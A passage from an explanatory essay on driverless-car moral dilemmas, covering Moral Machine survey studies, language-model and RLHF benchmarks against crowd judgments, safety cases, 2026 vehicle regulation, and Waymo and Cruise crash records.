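Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study, with 843 Americans. Its third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature being asked about. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent), although 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Awad and colleagues pointed out that support for equality had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the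 questions. The wording therefore affected how many people chose equality, but most still chose it for sex, fitness and status.

After the 13 crashes, Awad and colleagues also let visitors set a slider to show how important each factor should be, with the midpoint meaning that both sides should be treated alike. In these unpublished data from 585,531 people, the midpoint was the most common answer for sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians. It was also the most common answer for social status, although the same people had tended to save high-status characters in the crashes. Their slider answers still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally.

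The sliders are good evidence that the preference for the young doesn't come entirely from the forced choice, but they aren't an independent test. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier answers, so a person who had just saved several children found the age slider already set towards the young and had to move it back to express indifference. Awad and colleagues separately examined visitors who had moved a given slider and found the same pattern, but these visitors' sliders had also started at positions estimated from their earlier answers.

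### What "equal" could mean

Instructing a car to treat a man and a woman equally doesn't determine which way it should steer. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) separate two ideas that the word "equal" conflates. Impartiality means only that personal characteristics don't influence the decision. The car also needs a decision rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between victims.

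These rules are all impartial, but they have different consequences. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside that path, staying on course always kills the woman, while a random choice gives each an even chance of surviving. An impartial rule can also be foolish. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that will kill both a mother and her child if it stays on course, but only one of them if it swerves. A rule of staying on course would kill both in order to treat them equally.

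In the study, 102 people answered nine dilemmas, each with an impartial rule as the third option. They chose the impartial rule 68 per cent of the time. They chose it most often when the rule was to stay on course (76 per cent), followed by choosing at random (67 per cent) and alternating (61 per cent). They were much more willing to be impartial about sex (90 per cent) and status (74 per cent) than about age (41 per cent). With so few participants, the figure for age could easily be nine or ten points too high or too low, but it is far below what Bigman and Gray found.

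| How researchers asked about age | Result |
|---|---|
| Choice between two crashes (Awad and colleagues) | Young spared in about 75% of choices |
| Slider with a neutral midpoint (Awad and colleagues) | Most people favoured the young to some degree |
| "Treat equally" offered (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 77% chose it |
| Kill and save without considering age (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 61% chose it |
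| A particular impartial rule offered (Paulo and colleagues) | 41% chose it, 59% saved the young |

Researchers can find a large majority for ignoring age or a clear majority for saving the young, depending on the question they ask. The samples also differed, but even Bigman and Gray's two studies differ by 16 points. Nobody could responsibly base a rule about age on these answers.

Other results are more robust. People want to save humans before animals and more lives before fewer, and when given the option, they want cars to ignore sex, fitness and social status. An engineer could have written that list without consulting anyone, but it is useful to know that the public agrees. In Bigman and Gray's third study, 993 Americans chose between a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, and one that also considered personal features. Nearly 90 per cent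 chose the first.

### One crash or a rule for every crash

In a letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) rejected any use of the results in policy. If a basis for policy means enough evidence to choose a rule, the conflicting answers about age support that conclusion. But a government that bans distinctions by age would still benefit from knowing that many people will dislike the ban. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris attacks a more ambitious plan, in which researchers find out what the public prefers and use the finding to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best program. His criticism fits the voting proposal better than the original experiment, which left room for policymakers to overrule the public.

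Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that the experiment is based on the wrong question. Like Himmelreich, she treats an algorithm as a policy and asks what the world would be like if every car followed it. She imagines a supermarket car park where every vehicle swerves away from children and towards the elderly. Old people could no longer go shopping, although children could run about safely. Likewise, a rule that made cars hit jaywalkers to spare others would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

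Jaques's car park example exaggerates the risk. A car moving at 15 kilometres an hour can stop in about five and a half metres, on the assumptions used earlier for the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, so it would hardly ever need a rule about whom to hit. An old person's additional risk would be tiny. But Jaques is right that the risk would always fall on the same group, which a person judging a single crash has no reason to notice.

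Jaques also blames the focus on single crashes for tempting people to discriminate, but the evidence supports this claim less well. Bigman and Gray asked everyone a policy question, how cars should be programmed, and those given only two options still discriminated as visitors to the Moral Machine had. People discriminated less only when they also had the third option. Jaques could reply that the survey didn't make anyone think through a policy's effects, and she suggests building a game that would.

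### Putting risk back

If certainty distorts people's judgments, changing the probabilities should change their answers sharply. Krügel and Uhl tested this on 1,011 Americans, each of whom judged one case. In the ordinary trolley case, 92 per cent would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1 per cent chance of escaping, 91 per cent would still divert it. Support fell gradually as that chance rose, reaching 49 per cent when the chance was 80 per cent.

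That last figure is close to the even split we would expect if people compared expected deaths. Five people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying have one expected death between them, the same as one person who is certain to die. But if everyone had reasoned this way, support would have stayed near 100 per cent until the expected deaths were equal. The gradual decline suggests that at least some people reasoned differently.

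In a further study, an empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch and had to endanger either five road workers or one. When the chance of an accident was 1 per cent on either side, 90 per cent of participants thought the car should endanger the single worker. Support for this again fell gradually as the risk to the five became smaller.

These results are evidence against the strong claim that people judge risks in a categorically different way from certain outcomes, at least when they compare larger and smaller groups of strangers. They don't show whether steering a risk towards somebody is worse than letting it continue, because the car on the narrow road had no neutral course to stay on. Björn Meder and colleagues found in 2019 that people tend to favour a car that stays in its lane and brakes, even when this might not minimise the expected loss. Participants in the study by Paulo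 and colleagues also liked staying on course best.

In the German survey where participants positioned a car between two other road users, Krügel and Uhl rechecked whether people understood that the middle was safest. When they asked 51 participants to put the car where an accident was least likely, the average position was almost exactly central. Participants who had moved the car away from the vehicle carrying more people therefore probably accepted a greater chance of an accident deliberately. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a driving algorithm trained on the judgments of a representative sample could help build consensus. However, averaging people's answers can hide their disagreements in a survey about risk, just as it can in one about certain death.

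Surveys can also reveal expectations that designers have overlooked. Krügel, Uhl and Bryn Balcombe gave 1,138 Americans a dilemma in which the car would stop, call the police and record the accident after one of the two possible crashes but not after the other. This changed which crash people preferred, although the victims died in either case. Most participants believed that automated vehicles could already behave properly after a collision, but many of these vehicles can't reliably detect one. This finding gives engineers a definite problem to work on, which a ranking of victims does not.

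### Ordinary driving, judged by philosophers

Researchers at North Carolina State University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte have asked about smaller driving decisions, such as going five miles an hour over the limit or rolling through a stop sign. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?* describes their 2025 study of 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy. The scenarios varied in the driver's character or intentions, whether the driver obeyed the rules, and the outcome. All three affected how acceptable participants found the driving. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, weighed the three in much the same way as participants who put more emphasis on duties or virtues.

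Veljko Dubljević, one of the researchers, concludes that they can generalise the findings and that the technique has "tremendous potential for AI training". But the participants who agreed had philosophy degrees, and they may resemble one another in ways that other drivers don't. The paper calls for a wider range of participants.

The influence of outcomes is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to train a car on these judgments. A driver who rolls through a stop sign has taken the same risk whether or not a cyclist was coming. If people judge the lucky driver more leniently, what the software learns from their judgments will partly reflect luck. A designer would need judgments made before anyone knew how the manoeuvre ended.

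### Whether people do what they say

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), by Dries Bostyn and colleagues, compared people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas with their behaviour in a real one. Participants could let five mice receive an electric shock or press a button to send it to a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision. People were also twice as likely to spare the single mouse in a hypothetical version as in the real one.

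Critics objected that the researchers never asked participants which choice was morally right. Someone can believe sending the shock to one mouse is right but be unable to press the button. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) stood by their conclusion that people react differently to real dilemmas than to hypothetical ones. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, Bostyn nevertheless calls research on hypothetical judgments crucial to the field.

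The objection is a better defence of one use of the surveys than of another. Someone who wants to know what people think a car should do doesn't need to know what they would do themselves at the wheel. But Bonnefon and colleagues also drew conclusions about what people would buy, and Awad and colleagues predicted a public backlash. The mouse experiment can't show that these predictions about behaviour are wrong, but it is a reason to look for better evidence. Since August 2023, Waymo has had permission to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco without a safety driver, so researchers can now study people's actual decisions about whether to ride.

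### Marking language models against the crowd

When computer scientists use dilemmas as benchmarks, LaCroix argues, a program that agrees with most people shows only that it can reproduce their opinions. This differs from correctly labelling 85 per cent of a set of photographs, which shows that a program can recognise what is in them. Even if LaCroix is wrong that dilemmas have no right answers, a survey can't show whether the majority's answers are right.

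LaCroix considers the reply that there are no moral facts beyond what people accept, so agreement is the best available measure. He grants this but says researchers should then describe their scores as measures of social acceptability. He worries that a company could otherwise advertise a car as ethical because it did well on a set of trolley cases.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, measured agreement of this kind. He gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios to 75 versions of language models, the systems behind chatbots. For each model he calculated the effect of all nine factors, as Awad and colleagues had done for people, and then its distance from the human average:

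D = √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is a factor's effect on the model's choices and hᵢ is its effect on people's choices. A distance of zero would be a perfect match. Larger models tended to be closer to the human average, by about 21 per cent for a tenfold increase in size. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

Takemoto describes this as the emergence of more reliable moral judgment. The human effect of age shows why that doesn't follow:

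| How a model treats age | Its effect | Distance from the human 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Always spares the young | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Spares the young three times out of four | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Ignores age | 0 | 0.49 |

A model with a consistent view scores badly, whichever view it takes. The model that scores best spares the young about three-quarters of the time, as the crowd did. But the crowd's figure may reflect disagreement between people, and a single car that reproduced it would be inconsistent unless other features of the crashes explained its different choices. Measuring the distance to one average also discards most of the variety in human values that Takemoto says the framework captures.

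The measure also treats every departure from the average alike. If the human effect of saving more lives is also about 0.5, a model that ignores age, as the German guidelines require, would score almost exactly as badly as one that ignores how many people die. A model would also score worse for ignoring sex, fitness and status, even though most people in Bigman and Gray's survey wanted these ignored.

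Takemoto acknowledges that the human data come mostly from Western countries and that nobody has tested whether a smaller distance means better judgment in practice. A close match shows that a model can predict an average visitor's preferences in this game. That could help a company anticipate which decisions would surprise the public, but it is not evidence that the decisions are right or that the model can drive.

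### Training and testing cars on dilemmas

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, propose using human feedback to train the part of a driving system that would take over when braking can't prevent a crash. They wrote 200 collision scenarios, used 160 for training and kept 40 for testing. Two college students who had never studied ethical theory looked at pairs of responses and picked the more ethical one. A reward model then learned to give higher scores to the kind of response they preferred. It assumed that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B was

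P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, for instance, the rater should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. The driving software learned to choose actions with high scores.

The researchers scored the software against a rule of minimising casualties. It chose the correct action in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios when trained with the students' feedback. Accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent when they instead trained it directly on a reward they had designed. They concluded that the students had rewarded self-sacrifice and a reluctance to redirect harm, and that the software had learned ethics "as humans live it".

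Two students are far too few to support a conclusion about humans, as the researchers partly concede. The reward model may also simply have learned badly from very little data, which would explain some of the result more simply than a taste for self-sacrifice. Always swerving left would have been correct in half of the 200 scenarios, but the software trained on feedback never swerved left. A taste for self-sacrifice gives no obvious reason to swerve right but never left. The researchers also report that the reward model overfitted, meaning it picked up accidental patterns in the students' choices.

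Mbrice and colleagues also prevented the software from braking, so it could only stay on course or swerve to either side. They justified this by saying that the system takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision. But braking can still make a collision much less severe, and software trained this way would never learn to brake.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose using dilemmas for testing in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their method, metamorphic testing, needs no answer key because it compares a system's behaviour in two versions of the same scenario. If the versions differ only in a pedestrian's sex, for example, the car should behave identically in both. The researchers also require the car to protect humans before animals, minimise casualties and give priority to pedestrians who obey the law.

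They took these principles partly from the Moral Machine but didn't adopt its strong preference for the young. They followed the German guidelines and required equal treatment regardless of age. That was reasonable, but it means they used their own moral judgment to decide which of the public's answers to accept.

In a simulation, the researchers sent a car towards a pedestrian crossing at 100 kilometres an hour so that it couldn't avoid a collision. With an adult ahead and a child in the lane to the left, the car tended to hit the child. In another test it hit a person instead of a boar. In both cases, the car may only have been reacting to where the obstacles were. Swapping the child and the adult would help to show whether it was responding to age or just steering away from whatever was directly in front. On the earlier assumptions, a car at that speed needs about 83 metres to stop, so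 a safety engineer would first want to know why it approached a crossing so fast.

Comparing pairs of scenarios would be more useful in ordinary traffic. Tang and colleagues cite research in which perception software missed children at a rate 20 per cent higher than adults. A tester could place an adult and then a child at the edge of a crossing, have the car approach at 30 kilometres an hour each time, and compare when it begins to brake. If it brakes later for the child, engineers can recognise the defect without a survey and fix it.

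## How is the safety of automated vehicles decided without these puzzles?

Developers of automated vehicles usually begin by looking for hazards, then limit where the car may drive, test it in chosen scenarios, assemble the evidence into a safety case, obtain any approval the law requires, and monitor the fleet after release. A hazard such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van matters at every stage.

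### From a hazard to a speed limit

Hazard analysis begins with a list of the ways a car could hurt somebody and a judgment of how often each might happen and how bad it would be. Some hazards come from faults, such as a failed brake. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless systems in the European Union, treats these under "functional safety". It uses "operational safety" for hazards that arise from fog, low sun, missed detections or other people's foreseeable mistakes when nothing has broken. The pedestrian behind the van is an operational hazard, since even perfect sensors may not detect her.

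Engineers then work out what the car has to do. Suppose she comes into view 8 metres ahead, the software takes half a second to react, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier example. At 25 kilometres an hour, the car stops with about a metre to spare. At 30, it slows to about 14 before hitting her. At 50, it has barely begun to brake and hits her at about 48. Engineers might therefore require the car to pass a parked van at no more than 25 kilometres an hour unless it can move over. Moving over lets the sensors see round the van sooner and gives her further to walk before she is in the car's path.

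The developer also has to define the conditions in which the car may drive itself, which engineers call its operational design domain. These can include the area, type of road, speed limit, weather and time of day. A cautious developer might exclude unlit streets with vans parked on both sides. That protects pedestrians from the automated car, but the people who live on those streets get no service and still face the risk from human drivers.

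### Choosing the tests

The European regulation sorts test scenarios into three groups, and the van can appear in each. In a nominal scenario, the pedestrian waits visibly at the kerb beside the van. In a critical scenario, a child runs out while low sun dazzles the cameras. In a failure scenario, a sensor stops working as the car approaches.

Nobody can test an automated vehicle in every combination of conditions. Ten vehicle speeds, ten distances, ten walking speeds and ten levels of light make 10,000 versions of a single encounter with a pedestrian. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes how the statisticians Feng Guo and Xin Xing, with two doctoral students, drew a small set of tests from a large database of human driving, including both ordinary situations and rare, dangerous ones. Using recorded driving has a clear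 advantage over inventing cases, because the records show roughly how often each situation occurs. But they can't show much about situations that only automated vehicles get into.

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests. By the same calculation used earlier for road deaths, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A computer can do that quickly, but the result applies to simulated pedestrians. If real pedestrians hesitate or turn back more often, 3,000 successful runs may be weak evidence of how the vehicle will perform on real streets.

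### Testing common sense

A driving examiner watches a human learner for less than an hour and assumes that common sense will handle situations the test didn't include. In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), De Freitas and a partly different group of colleagues argue that we should not assume the same of automated vehicles. They propose testing common sense as part of testing whether a vehicle follows the rules of the road. They start from the driverless dilemma but change its premises substantially, keeping only the idea that a well-chosen situation can reveal how a driver behaves. Their position is more favorable to invented cases than the one in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*.

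Gaskell, who summarises the research on a blog, writes that a vehicle's driving should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. "Uniform" means treating similar situations alike, and "explainable" means that people can understand why the vehicle acted as it did. De Freitas and colleagues suggest a hierarchy, perhaps with safety first, road rules second and the flow of traffic third. The vehicle also has to determine when to break a rule, and by how much.

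A test using the van might have a solid line down the middle of the road and an empty opposite lane. A car programmed never to cross the line will squeeze past the van, while one that drives more sensibly might slow down and put a wheel over the line. The examiner could then add an oncoming car and see whether the test car waits. Examiners might disagree about what is "reasonable", but they would probably agree that brushing past the van at 50 kilometres an hour is not.

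The six qualities don't determine what a car should do in a driverless dilemma. Predictability favours braking in the lane, because other people can anticipate it. But a decision to swerve into one person to spare five would also be easy to explain. De Freitas and his colleagues might not see this as a serious gap, since they think such dilemmas have little technical or legal use.

### Gerdes's answer from traffic law

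Chris Gerdes, whose earlier ranking of pedestrians, vehicles and objects Goodall criticised, has since worked with engineers at Ford on a different approach that does give an answer. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) bases this approach on the duty of care that drivers legally owe to everyone else on the road. The car must maintain this duty to each road user, and may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another. It may break a traffic rule only when that is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision and does not breach the duty to anyone else.

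To put this into software, the engineers draw boundaries around the car. The duty of care envelope marks the smallest acceptable distance from other people and vehicles, given the car's speed, the grip of the road and what others can reasonably be expected to do. The collision envelope lies inside it, close to the car's outline. If the planner predicts that someone will enter the collision envelope, it may look for a way to avoid the collision, but it may not bring anyone else inside the duty of care envelope.

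Their worked example is almost the same as the pedestrian and the van. A pedestrian suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and braking alone will not prevent a collision. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line and goes round her. If a vehicle is coming, the car brakes as hard as it can and steers only within its own lane, even though it will probably hit her.

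The same rule settles many dilemmas about driverless cars without requiring the software to count people or estimate their ages. If five people are in the lane and one is on the pavement, the car brakes and does not swerve. In the tunnel case, it would presumably brake and steer as far as it could without hitting the wall, which is close to what Goodall thought a real car might do.

In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes defends this as a way to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. He adds that nobody can reliably calculate the outcomes of a collision, and that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability. He also thinks it is fair to ask companies what their cars would do in a dilemma.

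Gerdes's appeal to responsibility doesn't cover every case where the rule applies. If the car's brakes fail while five people are crossing legally, those people didn't create the emergency, yet the rule still forbids the car to swerve towards one bystander. If two people step out from opposite sides of the road, both are already part of the emergency, so a rule against involving outsiders doesn't determine which of them the car should avoid.

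D'Amato and colleagues also count any collision as harm, however minor. A car following their rule would not scrape an oncoming car's door to avoid killing a pedestrian. Even coming too close to the other car would breach the duty of care. The engineers acknowledge that requiring too large an envelope of space around other vehicles could rule out useful escapes, so setting its size partly means deciding how much risk a bystander should bear for someone else's sake.

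D'Amato and colleagues say that existing law provides the answer, but the law is more flexible than their rule. They quote Florida's conditions for the necessity defence, which excuses someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. One condition is that the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused, which requires comparing the two. They replace this comparison with a strict duty to each person, partly because that is simpler to program. They cite Thomson's 1985 article in support, although in that article she thought the passer-by was permitted to turn the trolley towards the one person.

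Their rule may still be good. It resembles Lawlor's, and engineers can put its requirements directly into a motion planner. But it rests on the moral view, at issue in Foot's hospital gas case, that endangering someone new is worse than failing to save someone already in danger.

### Putting the evidence together

Once the tests are done, the developer assembles a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In the van example, the main claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to people who emerge from behind parked vehicles. It would be supported by claims that the car recognises vehicles large enough to hide a person, slows before reaching them, and brakes as soon as somebody appears. The evidence for each claim could include sensor measurements, track tests with a moving dummy, simulations and recordings from public roads.

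A reviewer can challenge any part of this argument, for example by asking whether the dummy was ever as tall as a four-year-old, whether there were enough tests in the rain, or whether 8 metres is realistic for a tall van parked close to the lane. Reviewers are supposed to question a safety case's assumptions, whereas anyone reading a trolley case has to accept its stipulations.

The method depends on the developer thinking of the right hazards. Its estimates can also seem more precise than they are. If a team estimates that a pedestrian steps out once in every million passes, but people actually do so once in every 200,000, the true risk is five times the estimate.

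### The rules in late 2026

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the two texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They come under separate treaties and differ in status.

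Countries that have joined the treaty behind the global technical regulation, including the United States, must each decide whether and how to bring it into their own law. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a system in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it was still pending in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of participating countries object within six months.

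Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that the global regulation requires manufacturers to use audited procedures to manage safety throughout a system's life, test the system credibly, and provide structured evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor its performance on the road and fit equipment that records data.

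*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, quotes some of the draft's requirements for how an automated system drives. The system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. The draft sets no numerical thresholds, and none of the requirements Sidley quotes ranks one victim above another. In mid-2026, officials were still drafting guidance on how to interpret the rules.

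An annex to the European regulation addresses dilemmas. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics or treat the lives of people outside the vehicle as less important than those of its occupants. The wording on personal characteristics resembles a German rule. These clauses forbid some answers but don't specify whether to hit one person or five.

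Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which they must use when deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. The principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The Act contains no rule for choosing between victims. The government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

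In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard has been written specifically for automated driving. Sidley expected the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. Federal officials instead rely heavily on crash reports. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A 2025 amendment gave them five days to report the most serious crashes, including any that kills someone or in which the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

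### Monitoring after release

Once cars are carrying passengers, developers can compare their assumptions with what happens on the road. If the fleet keeps braking hard beside parked vans, the 8-metre estimate is probably wrong, and engineers can lower the speed before anybody is hurt.

Some hazards appear only when many automated cars are on the road. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, as their designers intended, and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before continuing. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, a problem that an analysis of one car at one junction would not have found. Waymo reported that its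 vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash or injury.

A more serious failure had happened in the same city on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

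Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and it found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car standing in traffic is a hazard. Here, this safety rule caused further injuries because the software had classified the crash incorrectly. Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe's finding that people expect cars to behave properly after a crash seems more important given this case.

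Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. California suspended its permits for driverless operation. Investigators also found that the company's early reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and later a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Monitoring eventually worked, but regulators had depended on Cruise to report its own failure accurately.

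### What the crash record shows

Waymo has by far the most evidence from driving without anyone at the wheel. Slotkin gives the company's figures for more than 220 million miles. Compared with human drivers on the same roads, Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 93 per cent fewer injuries to pedestrians, 84 per cent fewer crashes with cyclists and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections.

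These figures come without confidence intervals, which matter when crashes are few. If human drivers would have had 50 serious crashes over that distance and Waymo had three, the reduction would be 94 per cent. Because of chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 99 per cent, though even 82 per cent would be a very large improvement.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a more detailed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles through January of that year. They took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and compared them with human crash rates for the same kinds of vehicle, road and location. Waymo's rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96 per cent lower than the human rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 87 to 99. Its rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists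 were also significantly lower, and its rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 types of crash.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

The record can't yet show how much the cars reduce deaths. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or roughly 2.6 per 220 million. A fleet that was no safer than human drivers would still have about a 7 per cent chance of driving that far without one. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. City streets probably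 have fewer deaths per mile than the national average, in which case the fleet would need to drive further.

It is also unclear which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo could have done little to prevent the crash. But excluding such deaths would be unfair to human drivers unless researchers also excluded the crashes that human drivers could not have prevented.

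### How safe, and for whom?

The legal standards differ on how safe a system has to be. The European regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. The British Act requires a system to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports a similar standard in the UN draft.

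Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, 30 of them involving drink, speeding or a phone. If careful drivers would have had only the other 70, a fleet with 80 crashes over the same distance would meet the European standard but not the British one. More crash data can't settle whether it is better to approve the fleet, which would prevent 20 crashes, or to reject it, which would put pressure on the company to improve while worse drivers went on hurting people.

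An overall standard can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. If human drivers would have killed 80 passengers and 20 pedestrians, an automated fleet that killed 20 passengers and 30 pedestrians would halve total deaths but shift danger on to pedestrians, as a bull bar does. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a lawyer, therefore argue that doing better than human drivers on average is not enough. They want regulators to examine risk in more detail, including whether a car drives negligently and whether it transfers risk to vulnerable people.

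Waymo's figures are reassuring on this point, since pedestrians, cyclists and people in vehicles have all benefited. But these categories are too broad to show whether children benefited as much as adults, or poor neighbourhoods as much as rich ones.

### Writing the judgments into a planner

Anyone who programs a car to choose a path has to decide whose risk counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that planning software usually treats risk as possible harm to the automated vehicle, and proposes a planner that can switch to the perspective of other road users.

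*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, makes more of these choices explicit. Their planner generates many possible paths and calculates each road user's risk, or expected harm, on each one. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on speed, mass, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, for instance, the pedestrian undergoes about 95 per cent of the total change in speed. Harm is also higher for people who aren't inside a vehicle.

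The planner ignores age and sex, although Goodall's figures on age suggest that this makes its estimates less accurate. Geisslinger and colleagues accept the loss of accuracy to treat people equally.

If possible, the planner rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. In their example, a car stays behind a group of cyclists because overtaking would be too dangerous. The planner then compares the remaining paths partly by a cost for risk:

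J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk to everyone the car has detected, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. J_M depends on the worst harm anybody might suffer, however unlikely. J_R reduces the weight given to people responsible for the danger, though never to zero. Somebody has to choose each weight w. If an acceptable path is available, the planner also accounts for comfort and progress. Otherwise, it accounts only for risk.

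The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar.

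The results from the simulated crashes are less convincing. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and inaccuracies in the risk model. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car, so the researchers could not test the principle about responsibility.

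They gave every principle equal weight for these tests and left the final weights to public agreement. Because the formula is explicit, anyone can check what equal weights imply. Take two paths with the same worst possible harm, and express the risks in invented units:

| Path | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk | Average | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
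| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

On these terms, the planner chooses B, even though B makes the passenger worse off and doesn't help the pedestrian. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. This happens whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk. A designer could avoid it by lowering the weight on equality or by giving priority to the person at greatest risk, which doesn't reward making others worse off.

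Making values explicit doesn't ensure that the planner accounts for everyone. Its model adds up the risks to people the car has detected, and most of its uncertainty is about where they will go next. A pedestrian hidden behind a van isn't included in that total, so the formula wouldn't slow the car down for her. The hazard analysis has to do that, through its rule that the car passes parked vans at 25 kilometres an hour.

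## Have dilemmas shaped vehicle law and displaced other safety work?

The European ban on weighing people by their personal characteristics resembles an older German rule, which came from a commission that spent part of its time on dilemmas, so driverless dilemmas have had some influence on law. Critics also claim that the dilemmas have drawn attention away from better ways of making cars safe. This separate claim needs evidence that other safety work was lost.

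### The German commission's rules

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to write ethical guidelines for automated and connected vehicles. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the head of a motoring club. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led the commission.

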